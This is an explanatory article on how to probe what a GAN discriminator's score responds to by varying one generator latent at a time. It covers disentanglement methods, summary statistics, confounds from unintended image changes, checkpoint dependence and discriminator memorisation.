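# Finding what a GAN discriminator responds to by varying one latent at a time, and the problem of unintended image changes

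## What are a generator, a discriminator and a disentangled latent?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, either a real one from the training set or one made by the generator, and estimates how likely it is to be real. People who probe a trained discriminator want to know which features of the image, such as glasses, hair or brightness, affect this estimate. If the generator has a control that adds glasses to a face and changes nothing else, they can test the effect of glasses by adjusting the control and watching the discriminator's output, but such a control is hard to get.

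*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN framework, and the main methods for controlling a generator date from 2016 to 2020, when GANs were the leading image generators. One use of adversarial training in 2026 is to speed up text-to-image diffusion models, which normally build an image over many denoising steps. *ROAD* (2026) and the earlier methods it reviews use it to produce generators that need one step or a few. GANs also still make images on their own where data are scarce. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) synthesises embryo images with R3GAN, a simplified design from *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025).

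### The game and the best possible discriminator

Write G(z) for the image that the generator makes from the random numbers z, and D(x) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image x is real. Both networks train on one quantity, V:

V = (average of log D(x) over real images x) + (average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z)

The discriminator is trained to increase V by giving real images probabilities near 1 and generated images probabilities near 0, while the generator is trained to decrease V. In practice the two are updated alternately, and Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator update for each generator update. They also trained the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training, the generated images are so poor that D(G(z)) is close to 0, where log(1 − D(G(z))) gives the generator only weak gradients. Maximising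 log D(G(z)) leads to the same end point but gives much stronger gradients at this stage.

Now hold the generator fixed and ask what the best discriminator would be. Let p_data(x) be the probability density of x among real images and p_G(x) its density among the generator's images. Each image x contributes to V the amount

p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_G(x) · log(1 − D(x))

and the discriminator can choose D(x) separately for every x. An expression of the form a·log y + b·log(1 − y) has its maximum where a/y = b/(1 − y), that is, at y = a/(a + b). So the optimal discriminator is

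D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

The quantity to watch in a probe is the score, the output before its conversion to a probability, which equals log[D/(1 − D)]. Since 1 − D*(x) = p_G(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), the denominators cancel and the optimal score is

s*(x) = log p_data(x) − log p_G(x)

This formula affects how any probe result should be read, because a feature changes the score only so far as real and generated images differ in it. Suppose that 6 in 100 real faces wear glasses and 3 in 100 generated ones do. The best possible discriminator that could see only glasses would give a face with glasses a score of log(0.06/0.03), about 0.69, and a face without them about −0.03. If the two frequencies were swapped, glasses would lower the score by a similar amount, and if they were equal, glasses would have no effect. A discriminator that sees the whole image adds a second term,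 which compares how common the rest of the image is among real faces with glasses and among generated faces with glasses. So badly drawn frames can lower a face's score even when the generator produces glasses at the right rate.

When the generator matches the real distribution exactly, s* is 0 and D* is 1/2 everywhere, so an optimal discriminator gives no image a higher score than another. Trained discriminators fall short of this optimum, and some GANs use other losses for which the formula does not hold, so the formula is best read as the target of training with this loss.

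A classifier trained on labels differs from a discriminator mainly in where its two classes come from. For *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Karras, Laine and Aila trained a discriminator for their GAN and also classifiers for 40 facial attributes, which had the same architecture as the discriminator but learned from labelled celebrity photographs. A smile classifier has a fixed target, so it is a fault if its output depends on the background. The discriminator's labels only record whether an image is real or generated, and the generated class changes whenever the generator does. A discriminator whose score depends on the background may be working correctly, because the background may help distinguish its generator's images from real ones.

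### Codes, axes and traversals

The generator makes an image from a list of numbers z, called the latent code, and each number in it is a latent. A latent axis is one coordinate, or one chosen direction, in the space of these codes. A traversal starts from a base image G(z) and moves along one axis n, keeping everything else fixed, to produce the images G(z + t·n) for a range of values t. Latents are disentangled when each controls one feature of the image without changing the others.

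Definitions of disentanglement vary. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, require a one-to-one match between attributes and axes. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, split this into two requirements. Each latent should control a single attribute (disentanglement proper), and each attribute should be controlled by a single latent (completeness). The distinction is useful when probing a discriminator because the two failures affect the results differently. If three latents share control of the hair, varying one of them changes the hair only partly, so the measured response is weak but still due to the hair. If one latent controls both hair and head angle, a response attributed to the hair may be due to the head angle.

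The score is the network's output before it is converted to a probability (the logit). For a discriminator, a higher score means "more likely real". A flip is a change in the score that crosses the decision threshold and so changes the verdict. A side effect is any image change that a traversal makes besides the intended one. A confound is a side effect that may itself change the score, so a prober could wrongly attribute that change to the intended feature.

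There is no reason to expect an ordinary GAN to learn disentangled latents. The codes usually come from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction, so rotating every code leaves the distribution unchanged. If the generator's first layer reverses the rotation, the generator produces the same images at the same rates, and V does not change. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the coordinate axes of z as equivalent to random directions. Something other than the GAN loss has to single out useful axes, and researchers have tried adding a term to the loss, changing the generator's architecture, and searching a trained generator for them.

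### Training for the axes: InfoGAN

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split the generator's input into plain noise z and a small set of extra latents c, and reward the generator for images from which one can recover c. The reward is the mutual information between c and the image:

I(c; G(z,c)) = H(c) − H(c | G(z,c))

Here H(c) is the uncertainty about c before seeing the image, and the second term is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Computing the second term requires the true probability of each code given an image, which is unknown, so Chen and colleagues train another network, Q, to predict c from the image. The average of log Q(c|x), plus H(c), is a lower bound L on the mutual information, so training can raise L instead. The full objective is V − λL, where λ sets the weight of L. The generator and Q minimise this objective, while the discriminator maximises it.

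On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the generator took one latent with ten possible values, two continuous latents, and 62 noise numbers. Although training used no labels, the ten-valued latent came to represent the digit. Matching each of its values to a digit classified MNIST with a 5% error rate. One continuous latent controlled the slant and the other the width. On CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs, the generator took ten latents with ten values each. Some of these controlled head angle, whether the person wore glasses, the amount of hair, and expression from stern to happy. Varying a latent in the same way in a GAN without the extra term produced changes with no clear meaning.

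Anyone probing a discriminator with InfoGAN's latents should be careful for two reasons. First, mutual information rewards a latent for being recoverable from the image, and a latent that changes two features at once is just as recoverable as one that changes a single feature. When the generator rotated or widened a digit, it also adjusted stroke thickness and style so that the result looked natural. Chen and colleagues report this as a strength, but in a probe those adjustments are side effects. Second, in most of their experiments the discriminator shares all its convolutional layers with Q, and training Q shapes those layers to detect the features that c controls. An InfoGAN discriminator may therefore be unusually sensitive to the features that the latents make easy to test.

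### Building the axes in: StyleGAN

StyleGAN, the architecture of Karras and colleagues, changes the generator but not the discriminator or the loss. An eight-layer mapping network turns the random code z, of 512 numbers, into an intermediate code w, also of 512 numbers. At each layer of the network that makes the image, a learned linear map turns w into a "style", which is a scale and an offset for each feature map. The network normalises each feature map and then applies its scale and offset. The image starts from a learned constant, so z affects it only through the styles.

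Karras and colleagues argue that w can be less entangled than z because w's distribution isn't fixed in advance. If a training set has no long-haired men, the Gaussian distribution of z still has no gap where such faces would go. The generator must therefore distort the relationship between z and the features to avoid producing that combination, and a straight line in z then changes several features. The mapping network can undo much of this distortion because the distribution of w can have a gap.

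The generator also has separate noise inputs. Each layer receives its own image of random Gaussian noise, scales it and adds it to its feature maps. Resampling the noise while keeping the code fixed changes individual hairs, stubble, freckles and skin pores, but not pose or identity. A StyleGAN image therefore depends on both the code and the noise, so a traversal has to hold the noise fixed, along with everything in the code except the axis being varied.

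Wu and colleagues studied the styles themselves in StyleGAN2, the successor model, which has a single style number for each feature map. At a resolution of 1024 × 1024, the model has 9,088 style numbers, or channels, in all, and 6,048 of them act on feature maps. The 9,088 channels form a space called StyleSpace. On a disentanglement score where 1 is perfect, StyleSpace channels scored 0.75, the coordinates of w 0.54 and the coordinates of z 0.31. To find channels that act locally, Wu and colleagues computed which pixels respond to each channel and compared the result with a segmentation of the face into regions. Of the 6,048 channels that act on feature maps, 1,871 consistently affected one region, most often clothes or hair. Separate channels control whether an ear is visible, its shape, and whether it has an earring. The researchers needed only 10 to 30 example images to find the channels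 for a named attribute. They picked the channels whose values in the examples deviate most consistently from the average over all generated images.

### Searching a finished generator

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, point out that generators trained for disentanglement often produced lower-quality and less varied images than other generators. This was a good reason to use the best available generator unchanged and look for directions in its latent space.

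The most direct search uses labels. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) assume that for each yes-or-no attribute, a flat boundary divides the latent space into codes that give the attribute and codes that do not. To edit the attribute, they move a code z along the boundary's perpendicular n, which gives z + αn. For the conference version, *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 images, scored each with an attribute classifier, took the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest, and fitted a linear boundary to the codes of 70% of these. They did this for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. A direction found this way changes the chosen attribute, but also any attributes correlated with it. If older faces in the generated set wear glasses more often, the glasses direction will point partly towards age. To correct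 this, they subtract the overlap, replacing the glasses direction n₁ with n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂, where n₂ is the direction for age. This correction works only for attributes that have been labelled.

GANSpace, by Härkönen and colleagues, needs no labels. It samples many codes w from a StyleGAN and uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the codes vary most. A person then looks at how each direction changes the image and names the direction. In a face model, the second component mixed head rotation with gender, but applying it to only the first three layers left a fairly pure rotation. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled and that independent component analysis, a related technique, does better.

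Voynov and Babenko instead learn the directions. They freeze the generator and train a set of directions together with a second network, the reconstructor, which takes the images before and after a shift and predicts the shift's direction and size. Two directions with similar effects are hard to tell apart, so training drives them towards different effects. A direction can be easy to recognise and still change several features, so eleven assessors judged whether each direction worked consistently and changed only one thing. On MNIST, the share of positive judgements was 0.47 for learned directions, 0.06 for random ones and 0 for the raw coordinates. For BigGAN, a generator trained on a thousand kinds of object, the raw coordinates scored 0.66 and random directions 0.19, which conflicts with the idea that coordinates are no better than random directions. BigGAN's architecture probably explains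 this. It cuts the latent code into chunks and feeds each to a different block of the generator, as De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) describe in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*. Each coordinate therefore acts at a particular depth, and the rotation argument fails. On celebrity faces, the natural place to look for features such as glasses and hair, the learned directions scored 0.30 and random ones 0.29.

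## How does varying one latent reveal what a discriminator depends on?

To find out whether glasses affect a discriminator's score, one could sort photographs into faces with glasses and faces without, and compare the average scores. But the two groups would also differ in age, pose and lighting, and any of these could explain the result. A generator with a latent for glasses allows a better comparison, because it can make the same face twice, once with glasses and once without. The full procedure is:

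1. Draw many base codes at random from the distribution that training used.
2. For each base code, move one latent through a series of values within the range that the generator met in training.
3. Hold all the other latents fixed, along with any noise inputs.
4. Give each image to the discriminator and record the score.
5. Summarise how the score changes over all the base codes.
6. Repeat this for every other latent, with the same base codes.
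7. Look at the traversals that move the score most, and name the feature that changes in them.

If a latent has a standard Gaussian distribution, values from −2 to 2 cover about 95% of those used to train the generator. *Using Deep Learning for Robust Classification of Fast Radio Bursts* (2025), which varied latents to study a classifier of radio signals from space, used values from −3 to 3. Far outside such a range, the generator may produce damaged images, and the score may then drop because of the damage.

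Some discriminators also receive statistics about the whole batch of images, as in some of the Progressive GANs studied in *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). An image's score can then depend on the other images in its batch, so those should stay the same throughout a traversal.

Naming the feature takes human judgement, and people often disagree. Bau and colleagues asked online workers to describe 512 units, or channels, in one layer of a generator of living rooms. The workers saw patches from the images that activated each unit most. Only 201 of the units were given the same word in at least half of the answers. People named one unit "sofa" after seeing the 20 images that activated it most, but an automatic count over 1,000 images matched it to ceilings. Naming a latent from many ordinary traversals is therefore safer than naming it from a few striking ones.

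Changing a latent in the generator changes both the image and the discriminator's decision, so one can compare the two and name what the decision depends on. Switching off a neuron inside the discriminator would also change the score, but it would produce no picture of what the neuron represented. The generated images may also show that an axis is misnamed. If moving along a supposed age axis alters only a small patch of the face, or produces a face unlike any the generator normally makes, then the axis does not represent age.

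### An invented example

Suppose that a generator has two latents that work as switches, g for glasses and h for long hair. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are independent. Suppose also that the discriminator's score is

L = 0.5 + 0.1g − 1.2h + 0.8gh

and that the verdict is "real" when L is above 0. There are four kinds of image:

| | No glasses | Glasses | Effect of adding glasses |
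|---|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 0.5 (real) | 0.6 (real) | +0.1 |
| Long hair | −0.7 (fake) | 0.2 (real) | +0.9 |

Adding glasses raises the discriminator's score by 0.5 on average, though no single face in the example shows an effect of that size. The discriminator's decision changes only for the long-haired faces, which make up half the cases.

Testing a single base image would not have shown that the effect of glasses depends on hair length. Although each measurement would be correct for the face tested, someone who used a short-haired face would conclude that glasses hardly matter, and someone who used a long-haired face would conclude that they determine the discriminator's output.

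The averages depend on the images generated from the chosen base codes, as well as on the discriminator. If only one generated face in ten had long hair, the mean effect of glasses would fall to 0.18 and the flip rate to 10%, even with the same discriminator.

The term 0.8gh is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature on the score depends on the other. Suppose that an optimal discriminator's only inputs were glasses and hair length, and that the two were independent among generated faces. By the formula for the optimal score, an interaction of 0.8 would then mean that the odds of wearing glasses are about 2.2 (e^0.8) times as high among long-haired real faces as among short-haired ones. The discriminator would be responding to a combination that the generator produces too rarely.

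### What each summary leaves out

For each base code, the traversal gives a curve of the score against the latent's value. The mean score change is the difference in score between two points on the curve, such as "glasses off" and "glasses on", averaged over base codes. This average can hide effects of opposite sign, because they cancel.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, built an example in which they cancel completely. They simulated 1,000 observations from

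Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂·[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where each X is uniform between −1 and 1, and the bracket is 1 if X₃ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. X₂ has a slope of −5 in half the cases and +5 in the other half. They fitted a model to these data and plotted its average prediction against X₂, and the curve suggested no meaningful relationship. When they drew a separate curve for each observation, some lines rose steeply and others fell.

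The same plot works for traversals, with one curve per base code. Researchers can also report the mean absolute change and the standard deviation of the changes. Relying on averages alone can lead them to drop the wrong latents. The study of radio bursts plotted only the latents that changed the average probability by more than 0.1, which would exclude any latent whose strong effects on different base codes cancel out. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) also warns that a flat average curve can hide such effects.

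Individual curves also help show where an effect comes from. If a feature has no interactions, its curves all have the same shape and differ only in height. Goldstein and colleagues examined a model of Boston house prices and found that the average predicted price barely changed with the age of a neighbourhood's buildings, while individual curves diverged by up to about 14% of the observed price range. When they coloured the curves by number of rooms, they saw that predicted prices tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few, which probably explains the divergence. In the glasses example, colouring the curves by hair length would separate the two effects.

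The flip rate is the share of base images whose verdict changes. It matters to anyone who uses the verdict, but it depends heavily on how close the base images are to the threshold. An increase of 0.02 flips an image that starts at −0.01, while an increase of 5 does not flip one that starts at −7. In the example, long hair and glasses each flip half the cases, although long hair has a mean effect that is larger in magnitude (−0.8 against 0.5). The flip rate also needs a meaningful threshold. With the loss in the previous section, a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 1/2, but with some other GAN losses it has no such meaning.

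The score gradient along the axis, ∂L/∂zᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes for a very small step in latent i. One backward pass through the two networks gives the gradient for every latent. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) ranked a generator's style channels by such gradients, averaged over many images. But if glasses appear suddenly once a latent passes 1, the gradient at 0 may be close to zero even if glasses strongly affect the score. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, note that such local methods describe only the point where they are applied. Averaging over many points helps, though positive and negative gradients can cancel. Latents also differ in scale, so a fair ranking requires multiplying each gradient by its latent's standard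 deviation.

The share of score variance shows how much of the variation in scores a latent accounts for by itself:

share of latent i = Var(E[L | zᵢ]) / Var(L)

Here E[L | zᵢ] is the average score at a given value of latent i, with everything else drawn at random. In the example, this average is −0.1 without glasses and 0.4 with them, which gives a variance of 0.0625. For hair the averages are 0.55 and −0.25, and the variance is 0.16. The total variance of L is 0.2625, so glasses account for about 24% and hair for about 61%. The remaining 15% comes from their interaction.

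The parts add up to 100% because the two latents are independent. Francom and Nachtsheim explain the general rule. A model's output can be split into an overall mean, a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, and so on. When the inputs are independent, these terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Each term's share of the total variance is called a Sobol' index. An input's total index adds all its interactions to its own share, giving 39% for glasses and 76% for hair. These sum to 115% because both include the interaction. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the interaction equally and give about 31% and 69%.

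A variance share has no sign, so it cannot show whether glasses raise or lower the score. It can also miss a strong effect that averages to zero. In the formula from Goldstein and colleagues, X₂ has a share of zero, yet its interaction with X₃ accounts for 99.8% of the variance not due to noise. The total index for X₂ would include this interaction.

Some latents don't meet the independence requirement. The random numbers in z are independent by design, but StyleGAN's w coordinates and styles are not, because the network computes them all from the same z. Shapley values can handle dependent inputs, but they require many model runs or a fitted approximation of the model. Sobol' indices can also require a lot of computation. In the review's test on a ten-parameter model of material strength, an approximation fitted to 1,000 runs matched a standard method that used two million. A StyleGAN code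 has 512 numbers, so a full analysis would be considerably harder.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) objects that varying one input at a time cannot detect interactions and explores a rapidly shrinking fraction of the possibilities as inputs are added. Using many base codes answers part of this objection, since curves of different shapes show that an interaction exists. They do not identify the other latent involved. To do that, the prober has to vary two latents together and compute

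L(1,1) − L(1,0) − L(0,1) + L(0,0)

which gives 0.8 in the example. With 512 latents there are 130,816 pairs, so it makes sense to start with the latents whose curves disagree most.

### Why the score and not the probability

The discriminator converts its score L into a probability with D = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). This function is steepest at L = 0 and almost flat far from it. Raising the score from −0.5 to 0.5 moves the probability from 0.38 to 0.62, but raising it from −7 to −6 moves the probability only from 0.0009 to 0.0025. Averages of probability changes therefore give most weight to images whose probability was already near 0.5.

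This matters in practice because discriminators can be very confident. *Interpreting Galaxy Deblender GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studied a GAN that separates images of overlapping galaxies. In one example, the discriminator gave the generated images probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003 at early, middle and late stages of training. The last two correspond to scores of about −6.9 and −5.8, a difference larger than any effect of glasses in the example above. The first two may also come from different scores, since any score between about −7.6 and −6.5 gives a probability that rounds to 0.001.

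Scores (logits) also make interactions easier to interpret than probabilities do. If glasses and hair are independent among real images and also among generated ones, the optimal score is the sum of one term for glasses and one for hair. The two features would still appear to interact on the probability scale, but only because the sigmoid that converts scores to probabilities is steeper in the middle. *Explaining in Style* (2021) recorded a classifier's logits while changing one style coordinate at a time, whereas *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis* (2020) measured changes in probability.

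Scores are not directly comparable between discriminators because one may produce a wider spread than another. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of that discriminator's scores on generated images gives a fairer comparison.

### Switching generator units on and off

*GAN Dissection* uses a related measure for units inside the generator. Bau and colleagues wanted to know which units cause an object, such as a tree, to appear. They made one version of an image with a set of units U forced to zero, x_a, and another with the same units set to a constant typical of the object, x_i. A segmentation network, which labels the pixels of an image by object, then measured how much of object c each version contained. The average causal effect is

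δ(U→c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

where s_c marks the presence of object c, and the average runs over random codes and positions in the image. Replacing s_c with the discriminator's score, and the set of units with one latent, turns this into the mean score change between two settings of the latent.

In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people from the images. Switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared, and windows were similarly hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned to produce these objects as essential parts of the scene.

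They also tried to add doors to pictures of churches by setting the same 20 units to the same value in different places. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window or brickwork, and their size and style matched the building. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree, because later layers suppressed the change.

If a traversal of the latent that is meant to control glasses leaves the discriminator's score unchanged, the discriminator may not depend on glasses, or the generator may not have drawn any. Researchers have to check the images before interpreting the result.

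Bau and colleagues also compared targeted changes with random ones. When they switched off 20 units that seemed to cause visible flaws, the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units they switched off. Traversals along random axes can serve as the same kind of baseline in a discriminator probe.

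"GAN Dissection" studies the generator because it must represent everything needed to make an image, while the discriminator only has to learn how real and generated images differ.

### Heat maps show where, traversals show what

A more common way to examine an image classifier is a heat map, which colours the pixels or regions of an image by how much they contribute to the network's output. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) used a related technique on a discriminator's internal features and found that they responded to beds and windows in pictures of bedrooms. *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts* (2018) trained a discriminator to separate real images from flawed ones, and its heat maps highlighted heads, legs and other object parts.

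Saliency maps show which parts of an image affect the discriminator's output, but not which property of those parts matters. A bright area around the eyes could be due to glasses frames, lens reflections or skin texture. Varying one latent at a time can distinguish these if the generator has a separate latent for each. It can also test features that have no single location, such as overall brightness or head angle.

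In the galaxy study, a heat map of real images revealed a rectangular outline that nobody had noticed, but it did not show what the outline was. Li and colleagues found out by comparing the pixel values in two patches of background. Preparing the training data had involved moving and rotating some galaxies and filling the gaps with zeros, while the true sky was nearly black but not exactly zero. The discriminator had learned to recognise real images by the border of the filled area and could reject generated images without it, however realistic they were. Li and colleagues fixed the problem by filling the gaps with realistic random noise.

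A traversal could not have found this border, because traversals test only features that the generator can vary, and a generator that never produces a feature has no latent for it. A heat map of a real image can reveal such a feature. It therefore makes sense to use both methods, with heat maps of real images to find candidate features and traversals to test the ones that the generator can produce.

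The two methods have a simple mathematical relationship. For a small step, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂zᵢ = sum over pixels p of (∂L/∂x_p) · (∂x_p/∂zᵢ)

The first factor is the score's sensitivity to pixel p, which the simplest heat maps display. The second is how much the latent changes that pixel. A traversal therefore combines the discriminator's sensitivity with every change the latent makes to the image.

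### From the latent to the feature

Within a traversal, only one latent changes while the generator and discriminator stay fixed, so any change in the score must be due to that latent. The traversal therefore measures exactly how much the latent affects this discriminator's score over the base codes and range tested. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) similarly treats independent latents as causes of a classifier's output.

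To conclude that glasses affect the score, we must also assume either that the latent changes nothing except the glasses or that its other changes don't affect the score. Calling it the "glasses latent" doesn't make either assumption true, since a person chose the name after looking at the images and neither network uses it. The sum over pixels includes every change the latent makes, whether or not anyone noticed it.

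Suppose the glasses latent in the example also brightens each image slightly, and the extra brightness adds 0.1 to the score. This could produce the same scores as those in the table. Brightness would then account for the whole increase for short-haired faces. For long-haired faces, the glasses would account for 0.8 of the 0.9 increase, which is still enough to change the discriminator's verdict.

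An unintended change can also hide the discriminator's response to the intended one. If glasses raised the score by 0.5 and an accompanying change in skin tone lowered it by 0.5, the latent would appear to have no effect. Separating the two effects requires more images in which only the glasses or only the skin tone changes.

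## What does a trained discriminator's score respond to?

Even if a latent controlled only glasses, the results of varying it would need careful interpretation, because the discriminator's task changes whenever the generator improves. In the ideal case, the score is 0 for every image and every traversal is flat. A slope in a traversal therefore means that either the generator's images still differ from real ones or the discriminator has not reached its optimum.

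### The score depends on the generator and the checkpoint

In practice, training rarely comes near the ideal. In *Improving GAN Equilibrium by Raising Spatial Awareness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained StyleGAN2 on cat photographs and compared the discriminator's lowest score for real images with its highest score for generated ones. These scores should end up close together, but the lowest real score stayed above the highest generated score throughout training. With a gap like that, changing a latent can move the score a long way without moving any image across the threshold, so flips are rare.

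The optimal score compares how common an image is among real and among generated images, so if the two sets do not overlap at all, it is plus infinity for every real image and minus infinity for every generated one. The ideal traversal is then flat again, this time because no change to the latent could make the image count as real. Trained networks have finite scores that vary fairly smoothly between similar images, so their traversals still have slopes. The size of those slopes depends on the architecture, the regularisation and the length of training as well as on the images. *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* (2019) makes the related argument that, because a discriminator can always improve further, an explanation of how GANs in general perform has to include the dynamics of training as well as the ideal game.

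The galaxy study shows directly how the discriminator's evidence changes during training. Li and colleagues compared the generator's versions of one galaxy from the early, middle and late stages of training. Early on, the generator reproduced only the bright centre, and the heat map showed a white ring around it, where the pixels counted against the image. As the generator learned the surrounding parts of the galaxy, the ring grew thinner and darker. If that generator had had a latent for the brightness of the outer galaxy, varying it might have changed the score a lot early in training and only a little at the end.

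In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, the paper that introduced BigGAN, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) froze one network and kept training the other. The discriminator stayed stable when they froze the generator, and its loss fell slowly towards zero. When they froze the discriminator instead, the generator collapsed immediately, and the discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, rose above 300.

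That number implies that a high score need not mean an image looks real. BigGAN uses a hinge loss, in which a generated image adds 1 plus its score to the discriminator's loss, or nothing if that sum is negative. A frozen discriminator's loss on real images doesn't change, so the increase must have come from the collapsed generator's images, with scores in the hundreds. A high score can also mean that the generator is producing a kind of image that this discriminator never learned to reject. A traversal that goes far from the usual latent codes could produce such images too.

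*Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018) uses the dependence on checkpoint to evaluate models. It matches generators and discriminators saved at different points in training against each other and counts how often the discriminator judges images wrongly. A generator's average win rate depends on which discriminators it is matched against, so the paper treats these rates as meaningful only within one tournament. Likewise, a traversal result such as "glasses raise the score by 0.5" describes one discriminator checkpoint and one generator. The sign may reverse if the generator goes from producing too few images with glasses to producing too many.

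Taking both networks from the same checkpoint is an obvious precaution, but it may not exactly reproduce the pairing used in training. Brock and colleagues make their images with a moving average of the generator's weights over recent training steps because it gives better pictures, and StyleGAN2 models also use one. The discriminator trained against the unaveraged generator, so someone who downloads a published pair of networks may be testing the discriminator on images slightly different from those it learned to reject. Repeating the traversals at several checkpoints would at least show which effects persist.

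### What generated images cannot test

Traversals contain only generated images, so they cannot test a feature the generator never produces, such as the border in the galaxy photographs. They also cannot reveal flaws that all the generated images share.

Suppose every image from a generator has a faint grid-like texture that lowers its score by 5, while glasses raise the score by 0.5. The images with and without glasses both have the texture, so its effect cancels and the traversal correctly measures the effect of glasses as 0.5. Yet the texture accounts for far more of the discriminator's ability to tell generated images from real ones. GANs do leave such traces, including regular patterns in the image's frequencies. In the cat model, where every sampled real image outscored every generated one, a shared flaw could explain much of the gap without showing up in any traversal.

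Each latent's effect is easier to interpret when compared with the difference between the average scores of real and generated images. If that difference is 10 and glasses change the score by 0.5, glasses are a small part of how the discriminator separates the two classes, even if their effect is consistent. Explaining the rest of the difference requires real images, or generated images with the suspected flaw edited out.

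### Has the discriminator memorised its training images?

Scores for real images are harder to interpret because the discriminator may have memorised the images it trained on. Brock and colleagues suspected this when they saw the discriminator's loss approach zero during training and then jump when the model collapsed. They tested discriminators from models that had not collapsed on two sets of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection: the training images and validation images held out from training. Accuracy was above 98% on the training images and between 50 and 55% on the validation images, whichever regularisation method the model used.

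Brock and colleagues call the second figure no better than random guessing and conclude that the discriminator memorises the training set. They do not regard this as a fault, because in their view the discriminator's role is to distil the training data and give the generator a useful signal, and training does not explicitly require it to generalise.

An online forum discussion, *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, considered why a discriminator's score on the validation set would be near 50%. A network that accepted its training images and rejected everything else would score 0%, so the opening post suggested that discriminators might generalise surprisingly well despite memorising. One reply objected that a coin flip would also score 50%, so the result shows no generalisation. A later comment proposed that the score is near chance because the network behaves nonsensically on anything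 other than its training images and the generator's output. Another view was that the discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each training image, and the generator keeps approaching these regions as they shrink.

The discussion also includes doubts that memorisation is the full explanation. The discriminator has far fewer parameters than the training set has bytes, so it cannot store the images exactly. BigGAN also trained stably on JFT-300M, a much larger dataset, where the discriminator was trained on each image only four or five times, by one participant's estimate.

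The comparison with a coin leaves out the generated images. All the validation images are real, so 50–55% is the share of them that the discriminators accepted as real. With a loss near zero, the discriminators must have accepted very few generated images. If they accepted 2%, an unfamiliar photograph was about 25 times as likely to be accepted as a generated image was. So the discriminators could still tell unfamiliar photographs from their generator's output much of the time, even if they had memorised a great deal. The percentages don't show whether they did this by recognising something general about photographs, or only by recognising the generator's faults and treating everything else erratically.

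The distribution of a discriminator's scores carries more information than a count of the images it classifies as real or fake. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of a collection of cat photographs and of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs from Flickr. The scores of real and generated images overlapped at first, then drifted apart on either side of zero. Image quality began to fall at about the time the overlap disappeared, which happened sooner with smaller training sets. Meanwhile, the scores of held-out photographs came to resemble those of generated images.

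Karras and colleagues measure this shift with a ratio of average scores:

r_v = (training − held-out) / (training − generated)

The ratio is 0 when held-out photographs score like training photographs and 1 when they score like generated images. If training images averaged 4, generated images −4 and held-out photographs 0, the ratio would be 0.5. A second measure, the average sign of the training images' scores, needs no held-out set. It is 1 when all the scores are positive. Karras and colleagues aim for 0.6, which corresponds to 80% of training images scoring above zero and 20% below.

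To reach that target, Karras and colleagues apply random flips, rotations, shifts and colour changes to every image, real or generated, before it reaches the discriminator. The training program applies these changes more often when the measure rises too high. The distributions continued to overlap under this method, which they call adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA). When they trained without it, the gradients the discriminator passed to the generator became very simple over time, which they attribute to the discriminator relying on "only a handful of features".

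A traversal study that finds two or three latents with large effects and hundreds with none may look successful, but an overfitted discriminator could produce the same pattern. Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. De Mitri and colleagues repeat the claim that overfitting no longer occurred with ADA, even on small datasets, whereas *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) found that a discriminator trained with ADA on 1,000 faces still overfitted and did poorly on a validation set. The two accounts disagree less than they first seem to, because the ADA paper also reports that quality starts to deteriorate with 2,000 training images.

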